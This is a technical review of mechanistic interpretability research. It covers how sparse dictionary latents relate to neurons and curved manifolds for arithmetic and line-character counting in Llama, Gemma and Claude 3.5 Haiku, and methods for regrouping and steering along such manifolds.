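Of the 87 latents in the wider Llama Scope transcoder, 63 are neuron-aligned, each with a cosine similarity above 0.7 between its decoder and a neuron's output direction. That is an average of 2.25 latents per neuron, close to the two needed to copy both signs. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not report how many of the 56 signed neurons have a copy, so some may have several and others none.

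The other 24 latents have low encoder similarity to any neuron. Their decoders are still somewhat similar to the neurons' output directions, with cosines as low as about 0.5, but this does not show that they are partial copies. If a latent and a neuron both had an $\omega$ of 0.7, pointed the same way inside the subspace and were orthogonal outside it, their cosine would be 0.49 just because both write the same kind of information. To reach 0.7 in this way, both would need an $\omega$ of about 0.84, so the first group's similarity is better evidence of copying.

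The two groups also behave differently on ordinary web text. Shabalin and Piotrowski used each neuron's activation to predict when the matching latent would fire and scored the predictions by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The median AUC was 0.92 for the first group and 0.69 for the second.

Only 10 of the 24 latents are active on the final token of the addition prompts. Their activation grids show some periodic structure but do not closely match that of any single neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski could predict the grids from the activations of all 28 neurons, but not from only a few. Each of these latents therefore seems to respond to a mixture of many neurons. Together with the 63 aligned latents, they look like a case of dilution, in which partly redundant latents share the same circles.

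The separate second group appears in Llama Scope's transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest it may result from the activation threshold and from neuron-aligned latents that have not fully developed. They consider the 24 latents artefacts of incomplete training, mainly because removing them has no noticeable effect.

### A gap in the ablation results

To remove a latent, Shabalin and Piotrowski multiplied its contribution by a strength $\alpha$ and subtracted the result from the real MLP's output. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 removes the contribution, and setting it to 2 reverses its sign. The table also includes the result they give for zeroing the 28 neurons, which is slightly lower than the 24.1% in *Arithmetic in the Wild*.

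| What they changed | Strength | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 94.3% |
| The 28 neurons, set to zero | – | 23.6% |
| All 87 latents | 1 | 30.6% |
| The 63 neuron-aligned latents | 1 | 75.2% |
| The 63 neuron-aligned latents | 2 | 43.7% |
| The other 24 latents | 1 to 4 | no noticeable change |

Removing all 87 latents lowers performance almost as much as zeroing the neurons, so together they account for most of the neurons' effect. But removing only the 63 aligned latents lowers it by 19 percentage points, and removing the other 24 as well lowers it by a further 45. If the 24 never made a difference, removing the 63 should have lowered performance to about 30.6%.

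The paper's main text attributes the fall to 30.6% to the neuron-aligned latents, but the appendix attributes it to all 87 latents and gives 75.2% for the neuron-aligned ones. The main text's version would fit the idea that the 24 are irrelevant, but it leaves the 75.2% unexplained.

If the appendix is right, the 24 latents might represent a backup copy of the sum that matters only when the main copy is gone. A large combined effect could also occur without a full backup. Removing the 63 could leave the correct answer only slightly ahead of other answers on many prompts. Even a small contribution from the other latents could then determine the model's answer, although it would make no difference when the full signal was present.

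The 24 less specific latents could also reflect activity left over from the same neurons. In Gemma, neuron-aligned latents fire only about a third as often as the neurons they match. If the same is true in Llama, subtracting the 63 leaves the neurons' weaker activity. The 24 could describe part of that activity, which would explain why all 28 neurons together predict their activation grids. They would then be artefacts in that the model has no separate mechanism for them, but they would still carry information about the sum.

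The results at strength 2 show that small margins cannot be the whole explanation. All 87 latents are in the same layer, so removing one does not change the activation of another. The MLP output with all 87 removed is therefore exactly halfway between the output with the 63 reversed and the output with the 24 reversed. If later layers only added up scores for each possible answer and chose the highest, any prompt answered correctly under both reversals would also be answered correctly with all 87 removed.

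Accuracy is 43.7% with the 63 reversed and about 94% with the 24 reversed, so at least 38% of prompts must be correct in both cases. Accuracy with all 87 removed should therefore be at least 38%, but the reported figure is 30.6%. Either the later layers respond in a more complicated way, or one of the reported figures is wrong. The first explanation is quite possible because later layers contain nonlinear neurons, but the second is worth checking because the main text and the appendix disagree.

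### Tests that could settle the question

The most informative test would zero the 28 neurons in Llama, which leaves an accuracy of 23.6%, and then add back the contributions of the 63 latents, the 24 latents and all 87 in three separate runs. If the 24 alone raised accuracy substantially, they would carry a usable version of the sum. If they helped only when combined with the 63, they would look more like a correction to the main signal.

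Any such experiment needs a control for the size of the change. With the 63 latents removed, the researcher could subtract random vectors that lie in the 16-dimensional subspace and match the contributions of the 24 latents in length. If accuracy still fell to about 30%, the weakened model would be sensitive to any disturbance in that subspace, and the effect would not depend on what the 24 represent. Since only 10 of the 24 are active on the final token, removing only those 10 on that token would show whether they account for the whole effect.

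Another test could ablate the 50 latents in Shabalin and Piotrowski's own TopK transcoder, since they report ablations only for the 87 latents. If those 50 are almost all neuron-aligned and removing them brings accuracy close to 23.6%, the second group is probably specific to how Llama Scope's transcoders were trained. Training a Llama Scope transcoder for longer would test the explanation directly. If the explanation is right, the second group should shrink, and removing the aligned latents alone should lower accuracy more.

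The 24 latents may carry a usable version of the sum without Llama having a separate backup mechanism, because the transcoder could have divided the output of one set of neurons between two groups of latents. There is some evidence of redundancy in the model itself. Zeroing the 28 neurons leaves accuracy far above the chance level of 0.5%, so Llama must have other ways to reach the answer. When Yudin removed the 12 directions used by the probes at layer 18, accuracy on addition fell only from 92% to 86%. New probes then recovered the circles from two more sets of directions.

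Yudin's results are hard to interpret, however. Removing the first 12 directions at layer 18 lowered weekday accuracy by only 2 points, but in a second experiment, removing the directions of newly trained probes at the same layer lowered it by more than 40. The post does not explain the difference. Probes also find directions from which the sum can be decoded, which may not be the directions the neurons write to or later layers read from. If Llama does have backup neurons for addition, the clearest way to find them would be to zero the 28 known ones and look for other neurons whose removal causes further errors.

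## Latents for counting characters in a line

Numbers such as 36 and 1711 appear in a prompt as written digits, so a latent that tracks one of their digits may partly reflect how people write numbers. In fixed-width text, a language model has to track a number that isn't written in the prompt. Old emails, source code and court rulings often break every line at a set width. To predict where a line ends, a model needs to know how many characters the line already contains, although its tokens aren't labeled with their length.

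In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts the characters in a line. One of their prompts has a line width of 50 characters, and its last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. The next word should be "aluminum", which would not fit, so Haiku predicts a line break. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits, so Haiku should write it on the same line.

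The task therefore involves three numbers: the characters so far, the line width and the length of the next word. To measure how Haiku represents them, the researchers removed all line breaks from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability at every width.

### Ten latents for 150 counts

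This study uses a crosscoder with 10 million latents. A crosscoder is like a sparse autoencoder, but it reconstructs the activations of several layers with one set of latents. It suits this task better than a transcoder, which would miss most of the counting, because attention heads affect Haiku's character count about four times as much as MLP layers do, according to Gurnee and colleagues.

The researchers found ten such latents in the early layers. Each latent covers one range of counts, and for most counts two are active. One fires at roughly 35 to 55 characters and another at roughly 45 to 65. These ranges are approximate, since both latents were active on the word "called", at 42 characters.

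The ranges get wider as the count rises. Gurnee and colleagues compare this to the way people and animals perceive large quantities less precisely than small ones. The way Haiku counts may be part of the cause. Its first-layer attention heads estimate the count from the number of tokens since the last line break, at about four characters per token, and then correct for unusually long or short tokens. Probes trained after layer 1 have a typical error of five characters. Errors in Haiku's estimate could build up along the line, and a tuning curve drawn against the true count would then widen even if the latents divided that estimate evenly.

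A single linear probe predicts the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, but the representation of the count is curved. When the researchers averaged the residual stream after layer 2 at each of the 150 counts, the averages formed a twisting curve, and six directions captured 95% of their variance. The ten latents reproduce this curve closely, with slight kinks near each latent's decoder direction. We expect these kinks from the sparsity arithmetic, because they occur where the active pair of neighbouring latents changes.

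Ten latents that each cover part of a six-dimensional curve tile it rather than capture it compactly. Whether they also shatter it depends on how far they overlap. If only neighbouring latents fire together, 9 of the 45 pairs have positive coupling and the other 36 negative, so Bhalla and colleagues' measure $\rho$ is −0.6. If latents two places apart also fire together, $\rho$ is only −0.24, which is closer to dilution.

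### Why the curve ripples

A straight line is a poor way to store 150 counts because either the largest counts need very long vectors or neighbouring counts lie too close together to tell apart. The clearest code would make each count's vector similar to those of its neighbours and perpendicular to all the others, but this takes many dimensions. When a model compresses such a code into a few dimensions, some unwanted similarity remains between distant counts. As the distance between two counts grows, the similarity of their vectors falls below zero and then rises again. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern ringing, after a similar effect in signal processing.

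A small example shows where it comes from. Suppose that the counts lie on a closed loop, so that there are no ends to consider, and that the model has only five dimensions for them. The best approximation keeps a constant and the two slowest waves, each of which takes two dimensions. If all five dimensions have equal weight, the cosine similarity between two counts separated by an angle $\theta$ on the loop is

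$$S(\theta) = \frac{1 + 2\cos\theta + 2\cos 2\theta}{5}$$

This is 1 at $\theta = 0$, zero at 72°, −0.25 at about 104° and 0.2 on the opposite side of the loop. Higher-frequency waves would cancel these swings, but the space has too few dimensions to include them. The ripples also help separate neighbouring counts, placing them about 1.4 times as far apart as they would be on a plain circle of the same radius.

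The ringing appears in Haiku's average vectors, in the probes and in the decoder directions of the latents. Two latents can therefore have similar decoder directions even when they cover distant ranges of the count. Ringing also appeared in a simulation of 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled all the others. It seems to be a general result of packing an ordered quantity into a few dimensions rather than something specific to line breaks.

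The rippled curve and the number helix both combine waves of several periods. When the researchers described Haiku's curve using only waves, they lost at most 10% of the variance compared with using the same number of principal components. But the helix includes fast waves, with periods of 2, 5 and 10, while compression in the example above keeps only the slowest waves.

### Estimating the space left

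Haiku represents the line width on the line-break tokens, using a separate curve and family of range latents. To calculate the remaining space, it has to compare this width with the character count on the current token. An attention head can make this comparison because it computes a dot product between a vector from the current token and a vector from each earlier token, and takes more information from the tokens with the largest products.

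In the residual stream, the probe directions for counts and widths are most similar when the two numbers are equal, but even then their cosine similarity is only about 0.25. Gurnee and colleagues found "boundary heads" whose weights rotate the count curve relative to the width curve. After the rotation, each count lines up with a slightly larger width, with a cosine similarity close to 1. The heads therefore attend to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full, and the same rotation works for every width. If counts and widths lay on straight lines, the dot product would only multiply the two numbers, so it would grow steadily instead of peaking where they nearly match.

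One boundary head can't distinguish all the distances to the end of the line, because its output is similar when 5 and 17 characters remain. Haiku uses several heads with different offsets. Each head's output varies along nearly a single direction, but their sum traces a two-dimensional curve that separates all the distances. Like the latents, the heads respond to different, overlapping parts of the range. No sparsity penalty was applied to these heads, so some of the division into ranges is present in the model itself.

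In its later layers, Haiku represents the space left on the line and the length of the next word along roughly perpendicular directions, so one flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that do not. On real text, a boundary in three dimensions predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91. Some of the errors occurred because Haiku had not predicted the word that actually came next.

### Changing the count

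To test whether Haiku uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues removed the main directions of the count from an early layer. Haiku's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. They also changed the count directly in the aluminum prompt by replacing the average vector for the true count with the average for another count, on the last two tokens and in three adjacent early layers. Changing only the six-dimensional part was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line. The same method worked for the space left in the line, which takes up only two dimensions.

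*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* reports that removing the count's subspace at layer 5 of an open model raised the average error in the position of line breaks from 7.6 to 22.5 characters at a line width of 150. Removing only a simple helix with one circle had little effect except on wider lines, so the model's behaviour seems to depend on more of the curve than this simplest approximation captures.

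Haiku's counting can also go wrong when the text contains a misleading marker. In code diffs, the string "@@" can mark a place from which to start counting, and some of the heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attend to this string. In the aluminum prompt, Haiku gave the line break a probability of 0.79, but adding "@@" disrupted this prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings that the researchers tried left the line break as the top prediction. The few that disrupted it substantially were mostly code symbols, and strings with a larger effect also tended to draw more of the counting heads' attention.

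All of these experiments change a subspace or the attention to it, and none removes any of the ten latents. They are good evidence that Haiku uses the curve, but they do not show that these ten latents are a better way to divide the curve than another.

### Two descriptions and what they cost

Gurnee and colleagues treat the latents and the curve as two descriptions of the same mechanism. Each step of the task has a version in both:

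| Step | Described with latents | Described with curves |
|---|---|---|
| Characters so far | ten range latents, two or three active at a time | a position on a curve in six dimensions |
| Comparison with the line width | many interactions between count latents and width latents | a rotation with one offset per head |
| Space left | latents for different distances from the line's end | a position on a curve in two dimensions |
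| Whether the next word fits | latents that promote or suppress a line break | a flat boundary between two regions |

The latent description is accurate apart from reconstruction error, but the researchers think it is needlessly complicated and call the extra burden a "complexity tax". The second row shows the difference best. If the line width also had ten latents, a full account of one boundary head would list 100 interactions, while the geometric account needs only the two curves and an offset.

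The geometric account takes researchers more time and requires them to know which quantity to look for. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to trace the mechanism with probes and patching, without latents, and made little progress. They were probing for quantities that Haiku does not represent cleanly, and they did not expect it to represent the line width only on line breaks. They found the right quantities by using latents, although dozens of these seemed to be vaguely about line breaks until the researchers plotted them on artificially wrapped text. For a quantity that nobody has thought of measuring, the longer description in terms of latents may be the only one available.

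Gurnee and colleagues compared three dictionaries of different sizes and found very similar tuning curves, including the widening ranges. They suggest that the start of the line, where the count is zero, fixes the position of the first latent and so of the rest. The similarity is some evidence that the ten latents are not an arbitrary division of a smooth curve. It is also evidence against Michaud and colleagues' concern that a larger dictionary would keep dividing a manifold more finely.

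Haiku's errors could hide some finer division, though much finer tiling would probably have been visible. With a typical error of five characters, a latent that responded to only one value of Haiku's estimate would have a tuning curve about 12 characters wide at half its height, while the reported ranges are around 20 characters wide or more. Three of the latents cover roughly the same 20 to 45 characters but differ in other ways. One is active at all line widths, another prefers wide lines, and the third prefers tokens near the end of the line.

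### Matching neurons in Gemma 3 4B

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared latents with neurons in Gemma 3 4B, using an open transcoder with about 262,000 latents per layer. Gurnee and colleagues did not make this comparison for their latents. Shabalin and Piotrowski wrapped passages of *Pride and Prejudice* at widths from 30 to 80 characters and plotted tuning curves for every neuron and latent. They then kept the latents whose curves had a clear peak between 10 and 70 characters that was 8 to 35 characters wide at half its height.

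Across the model's 34 layers, 142 latents passed this loose test, and 27 of them (19%) were neuron-aligned, meaning their weights closely match one neuron's. The share is much higher among the clearest examples. Seven of the eight cleanest latents in layer 20 have a tuning curve that resembles a single neuron's, with correlations from 0.44 to 0.98.

One of the seven matches its neuron in the tuning curve but not in the weights. This is weak evidence of a copy, because smooth curves with one hump easily resemble one another. The eighth latent, which has a broad curve, has a correlation above 0.7 with 462 neurons but matches the weights of none. Six of the eight latents are therefore well-supported copies.

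These six latents suggest that Gemma's neurons already divide the count into ranges. However, most counting latents may not match individual neurons. Neuron-aligned latents fire more often than others, which makes their tuning curves easier to measure, so selecting the cleanest curves may favour them. The transcoder can also divide a single neuron's range further. In layer 21, two latents match the same neuron but peak at slightly different counts.

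In Gemma 3 4B, the character count forms a smooth spiral only around layers 18 to 22, whereas Haiku has its curve by layer 2. Gemma's count subspace affects behaviour more strongly in layers 0 to 5, where the counts form something like a compressed line. The cleanest latents therefore come from layers where the count seems to matter less, although removing neurons with peaked tuning curves in those layers still makes line breaks slightly less accurate.

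### Other open models

Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, looked for the same curve in several model families. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters, then measured how often each model predicted the line breaks and how well a linear probe could recover the character count from each layer. The last column of the table gives the share of variance that three directions capture in the average vectors for each count.

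| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best probe $R^2$ | Best layer | Variance in three directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 11 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 5 | 95.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | not reported | 0.791 | 5 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-160M | 36.1% | 0.744 | 3 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410M | 63.8% | 0.724 | 6 | 97.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 63.9–75.1% (range for Gemma 3) | 0.491 | 18 | 98.2% |
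| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% (range for GPT-2) | 0.363 | 6 | 78.8% |

GPT-2 is the clearest failure. Even its largest version, GPT-2 XL, predicts only 19.7% of the line breaks, far fewer than the smaller Pythia-410M. Sinii and Balagansky suggest that training data matters more than size, since a model needs to have seen enough wrapped text. The T-Tech study also measured whether the average vectors keep turning in one direction as the count rises. In Llama 3.1 8B, 99.2% of the steps turn the same way, compared with 57.7% in GPT-2, which is close to no consistent direction.

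The replication partly failed in Gemma 3 4B. Its model family predicts line breaks well, but a linear probe recovers the character count less accurately from it than from Pythia-160M, which is much worse at the task. The probe works best at layer 18, where Shabalin and Piotrowski saw the spiral emerge. The early layers may represent the count in a form that a linear probe cannot read well, or they may represent something else that helps predict line breaks, such as the space left in the line. The best layer was not among the first two in any of the seven models, so the very early curve in Haiku did not replicate either.

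Sinii and Balagansky then examined open sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-2, ranking latents by how much their average activation varied with the character count. Many of the top latents have a tuning curve with a single peak. One in Llama peaks near 62 characters and one in Gemma 2 9B near 69, and the peaks of the top 20 latents are spread over almost the whole line. In GPT-2, the curves are less clean and tend to peak near the ends of the line. The automatic labels for these latents often don't mention position, so a search of the labels would miss many of them.

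Every line in the study was about 150 characters long, so a latent that peaks at 140 could be tracking either the characters so far or the ten that remain. Gurnee and colleagues could separate the two because they varied the line width. Sinii and Balagansky also tested whether the latents preserve the curve by projecting the average vectors onto the span of the latents' directions. In Llama and Gemma 2, the projected curve nearly coincided with the original. This shows that the curve lies almost entirely within that span, but the latents' actual activations might not reconstruct it, because a projection can combine the directions in any proportions, including negative ones.

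### The absence of digit latents

None of these studies reports a latent that responds to the last digit of the character count, such as one for counts ending in 7. Two of them were very unlikely to find one, because Gurnee and colleagues looked for smooth tuning curves, and Shabalin and Piotrowski required a peak at least eight characters wide, whereas a wave with a period of 10 characters is only five characters wide at half its height. Sinii and Balagansky ranked latents by variance alone, so their search could have found digit latents, but they describe only a few of the top latents individually.

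The shape of the curve is better evidence. In Llama 3.1 8B, three directions account for 97.1% of the variance between the average vectors for different counts, and the curve completes about one turn over the whole line. A circle of period 10, which is prominent in the same model's vectors for written numbers, can therefore account for little of this variance.

The model's uncertainty about the count could produce this result by itself. If Haiku's estimate is off by about five characters and the errors follow a normal distribution, averaging over many lines shrinks a wave of period $P$ by a factor of

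$$e^{-2\pi^2 \cdot 5^2 / P^2}$$

This factor is 0.95 for a period of 100 and 0.82 for a period of 50, but only 0.007 for a period of 10. A digit circle based on Haiku's own estimate would therefore be almost invisible in plots against the true count. It would also be nearly useless to the model, because the last digit of such a rough estimate barely predicts the last digit of the true count.

The task alone does not seem to explain the absence of digit latents. Predicting a line break only requires comparing sizes, but so does GPT-2's year comparison, and its transcoder still had latents for parity and last digits. Unlike character counts, the years appear as written numbers, and the model has their exact values. Digit latents could depend on either difference. A long list of unnumbered items might help separate the two, because a model could count the items exactly with no digits in the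 text. Gurnee and colleagues found latents for particular rows and columns of tables, and the row and column numbers also form rippled curves. They report no digit latents there, but they do not describe a search for them.

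## Recovering the whole curve from its pieces

Gurnee and colleagues could put Haiku's ten counting latents back together because they knew which quantity to plot them against. Ameisen and colleagues sorted the addition latents into groups by hand. Neither approach is practical for a dictionary of 32,000 latents when nobody knows which quantities the model tracks. Some methods look for groups automatically, using the directions that latents write or the tokens they fire on. Others change the dictionary so there is less to put back together.

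### Grouping latents by direction

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels and colleagues expect a sparsity penalty to spread many latents around a circle. Neighbouring latents should then have similar decoder directions, which suggests a procedure in three steps:

1. Measure the cosine similarity between decoder directions and cluster the latents by it.
2. Run many activation vectors through the autoencoder and rebuild each one from a single cluster, leaving out tokens on which none of its latents fires.
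3. Plot the rebuilt vectors along their main directions of variation and check for a shape that does not split into simpler parts.

On artificial data with two circles in perpendicular planes, this method recovered both circles almost exactly. The table shows the results for two language models.

| | GPT-2 small, layer 7 | Mistral 7B, layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | about 25,000 | 65,536 |
| Clusters | 1,000 | about 2,700 |
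| Clusters inspected by eye | about 500 | about 2,000 |
| Days of the week | circle | circle |
| Months | circle | circle |
| Years 1900 to 1999 | circle | not found |

Tokenization probably explains why the search found no circle of years in Mistral. The points on GPT-2's circle come from tokens that are whole years, but Mistral's tokenizer splits 1987 into four digits, so no single token represents the year. No circle for ordinary numbers was reported in either model.

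To check the shapes without relying on their own eyes, Engels and colleagues defined two scores for a two-dimensional set of points $f$:

$$S(f) = \min_{\text{rotations}} I(a;b), \qquad M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\!\left(|v\cdot f + c| < \epsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(v\cdot f + c)^2]}\right)$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the two coordinates after a rotation, and $I$ is their mutual information, the number of bits of information that one gives about the other. If some rotation makes $S$ close to zero, the shape is two independent features plotted together. $M_\epsilon$ is the largest share of points that fit inside one narrow band, with $\epsilon = 0.1$. A high $M_\epsilon$ suggests a mixture of features that are rarely active together. GPT-2's weekday cluster had $S = 0.95$ bits and $M_\epsilon = 0.475$ in its clearest plane.

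When the researchers averaged these scores over several planes and ranked all 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by $S(1 - M_\epsilon)$, days came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. The ranking helps narrow a search, but it depends on how the scores are combined. Under another rule, days came 8th, years 12th and months 105th.

A good score does not show that the model has a continuous curve. Seven isolated points at the corners of a regular heptagon would score about 1.95 bits and 0.29, which is better than the real cluster on both measures. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the days and months lie at separate corners with mostly nothing between them. In Mistral, "weekend" lies between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January, but these are additional words with their own positions.

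Under the definition, a number code can count as two features even if the model uses it as one. Suppose a dictionary describes 0 to 99 with latents for the tens digit and the units digit. If all the numbers are equally common, the two digits are independent, so the rebuilt vectors split into two independent parts, which the test would treat as separate features.

### Whether the model uses the recovered circle

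Finding a circle in a cluster does not show that the model computes with it. GPT-2 has a circle for weekdays, but it correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is", about as many as it would by guessing.

Mistral answered 31 of the 49 correctly, which made a causal test possible. Engels and colleagues moved the weekday to a different position in the plane found from the cluster and replaced the rest of the activation vector with its average. At layer 8, this gave the answer for the new day a score (logit) 2.01 higher than the original answer's. Using the plane of a circle fitted directly to the model's vectors with weekday labels gave a lead of 2.58. At layer 6, the cluster's plane still gave a lead of 2.32, while the directly fitted plane had almost no effect.

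This is good evidence that clustering can recover something the model uses, and the plane may depend less on the peculiarities of one layer than a fitted probe does. But the test covered only weekdays. It also removed everything outside the plane, so it shows that the circle is enough to change the answer, but not how much Mistral normally depends on it.

### Why similar directions can miss digit latents

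Clustering by direction assumes that latents for neighbouring values point in similar directions. A number code with several circles can break this assumption. If the circles of periods 2, 5 and 10 have equal radii, the cosine between two units latents depends only on how far apart their digits are:

| Difference between the digits | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.04 | 0.17 | −0.71 | 0.17 | −0.33 |

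For Mistral, Engels and colleagues removed links with a cosine below 0.5, which would leave each of these ten latents in its own cluster. Ten latents on a plain circle of period 10 would stay together, because neighbouring latents would have a cosine of 0.81. Not finding a circle for ordinary numbers is therefore weak evidence that the dictionaries lack digit latents.

Bhalla and colleagues note that latents on the same manifold need not point in similar directions. Latents that act as coordinates may be perpendicular, and latents that cover neighbouring patches may also point in different directions. They propose grouping latents by when they fire, since latents for one quantity should either fire together or fire only at different times.

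### Grouping latents by when they fire

Their method first reduces each latent to a value $s_i$, which is +1 when the latent is active and −1 when it is not. It then fits an Ising model, which physicists originally used for interacting magnets:

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

The term $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ fires overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures the dependence between latents $i$ and $j$ that remains after accounting for all the others. Fitting adjusts these values to make each latent's state as predictable as possible from the states of the rest.

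Suppose a dictionary has one latent for each tens digit and one for each units digit, 20 in all. It is run on a million tokens of text that include 20,000 two-digit numbers, with 00 to 99 equally common, so each latent fires 2,000 times. For two pairs of latents, the table compares how often both fire together with how often they would if they fired independently.

| Pair of latents | Expected in all the text | Expected among numbers only | Observed |
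|---|---|---|---|
| "ends in 7" and "40 to 49" | 4 | 200 | 200 |
| "ends in 7" and "ends in 6" | 4 | 200 | 0 |

A simple count over all the text easily detects the first pair, which fires together 50 times as often as chance predicts. It barely detects the second pair, "ends in 7" and "ends in 6", because the observed count of 0 is not very different from the 4 expected by chance. The Ising model does better because the tens latents indicate whether a token is a number. Given that information, the expected count for the second pair rises to 200, so the model gives the pair a strong negative coupling.

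Bhalla and colleagues then ignore the signs and run a community-detection algorithm on $|J|$ to look for sets of latents with strong links inside the set and weak links outside it. In the example, all 20 latents form one group, because tens and units attract each other while latents of the same type exclude each other. Finally, the researchers keep a group only if a few directions account for most of the variation in its activations.

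The method assumes that latents fire together because they represent a shared quantity, but they can also fire together because their topics occur together. A latent for amounts of money fires on many of the same tokens as the digit latents, so it could easily end up in their group. Reducing activations to on and off also discards how strongly each latent fires, so a latent whose activation rises steadily with magnitude would look the same as one that fires equally on every number.

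### What the grouping found in Llama

Before searching a whole dictionary, Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity on nine latents from Llama 3.1 8B, three each for colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings and the probability that one latent fires given that another fires separated the three groups most clearly. Decoder similarity and the correlation between activation strengths failed to separate them. This supports using firing patterns, but nine hand-picked latents are a small test. The simpler conditional probability also did about as well as the Ising model.

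They then applied the full procedure to one of their smaller autoencoders for Llama, with 64 latents active on each token. The procedure recovered known manifolds for temperature, colours and political bias, along with a new one for how uncertain a scientific measurement is. Temperature is the only numeric curve among them. They do not report recovering years or ages, although researchers had already found digit and decade latents for the years.

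Even the temperature curve may have little to do with digits, because its vectors come from a word after the number. Goodfire's blog post shows a latent for cold weather at one end of the curve and one for extreme heat at the other. These latents could respond to how warm the weather is, whether or not the text gives a number. A search that recovered the curve for plain number tokens would be better evidence that the method can reassemble a number code.

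The shape researchers see also depends on how they display a group of latents. Bhalla and colleagues got the clearest picture by projecting the model's vectors onto the space spanned by the latents' directions. This projection ignores how strongly each latent fires, so it can show a neat curve even when the latents reproduce it poorly. Engels and colleagues used a stricter test, rebuilding the points from the latents' activations.

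### Why steering with one latent leaves the curve

Steering means changing a model's activity to change its output, often by adding one latent's decoder direction. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this often fails because it moves the activation off the manifold, but they do not test this explanation. The geometry is easy to check on a circle of period 10 with radius 1.

The digit 4 sits at 144° and the digit 6 at 216°. Adding the latent for 6 to the vector for 4, at its usual strength of 1, gives a vector of length 1.62 at 180°, the position of 5. For the vector to point closer to 6 than to 5, the added strength must exceed 2.62, and by then the vector is more than three times as long as any number's vector. If the two digits are opposite each other, such as 1 and 6, adding the new latent at strength 1 cancels the vector.

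The solution is to remove the old latent as well. Subtracting the direction for 4 and adding the one for 6 gives exactly the vector for 6. Gould and colleagues did this when they replaced one digit with another in Pythia, although many edits still failed. A vector off the curve can still be useful. Feucht and colleagues had to enlarge Llama's circles tenfold before rotating them reliably changed the answers.

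### Steering along the curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested whether following a curve gives more natural outputs than following a straight line. They used layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B and four tasks involving weekdays, months, letters and ages. A typical age question was "Alice is 7, Bob is 5 years older. How old is Bob?"

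For each task, they averaged the activation vectors of all questions with the same answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve to the model's normal output probabilities. They then moved the activation from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the first curve or in a straight line, and measured how far the outputs strayed from the second curve. Lower scores mean more natural outputs:

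| Task | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Probability passed from each value to the next along the curve, but jumped between non-neighbouring values along the straight line. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* shows a straight path from Monday to Friday where words that are not weekdays become the most likely output.

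The researchers also worked backwards, searching for activations that would move the outputs along their natural curve. The resulting paths resembled the fitted activation curve, with an $R^2$ of 0.75 to 0.78 for weekdays, months and letters, but 0.47 for ages, the only task here whose answers are numbers. Straight lines did worse in every case.

These experiments do not test steering with a single latent, because the straight line joins two labelled averages. The comparison also favours the curve, which passes through the average for every answer along the way, while the line uses only the averages at the two ends. A chain of short straight segments through the same averages might do nearly as well, and Bhalla and colleagues' smooth steering in Llama followed such a chain. Steering with a dictionary of latents for neighbouring values could follow a similar path by turning one latent down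 while turning the next one up.

Smooth steering also doesn't show that the values between the averages represent anything in the model. Gupta and colleagues found the steps on the weekday circle when they steered at layer 2, even on the same questions. At layer 28, the model has little computation left, so a gradual change in the activation passes almost directly into the output probabilities. After steering at an early layer, later layers can still treat the vector as one day or another.

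They also tested what a position between two days might represent. Moving halfway from one day towards the next changed the hour that Llama predicted by less than 0.02 hours, while moving the same distance in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. When a sentence expressed uncertainty about the day, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the vector stayed in line with one of the days and moved towards the centre of the circle, rather than to a position between the days. At an even split, its distance from the centre was 21% to 27% smaller. A separate latent for each day could represent this well, because lower activation would mean less confidence in that day.

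Steering along a curve requires a researcher to choose a quantity, write prompts that vary it and label the answers. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) uses the same four tasks and aims to remove the need for labels by having an autoencoder learn the geometry. It still starts from about a thousand activations per task, all from prompts about one known quantity, so the researcher must still know which quantity to look for.

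### Dictionaries built for curved shapes

Goodfire does not think regrouping latents after training is the most efficient approach, and says it is developing dictionaries designed to recover whole curves. One option is to give each latent several dimensions, as Fel and colleagues do with their blocks of directions.

The researcher has to choose the block size before training, and the choice affects how the dictionary represents numbers. The circles of periods 2, 5 and 10 together occupy five dimensions, because the period-2 circle needs only one, so a five-dimensional block can hold the whole units code. With two-dimensional blocks, the dictionary could represent the code exactly either by using three blocks at once as coordinates, or by giving each block two of the ten digits and using one block at a time. A limit on active blocks favours the second option, which would again divide the units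 digits among several parts of the dictionary. Blocks large enough for the full helix need eight dimensions, which is wasteful for a concept such as Arabic script that needs only one.

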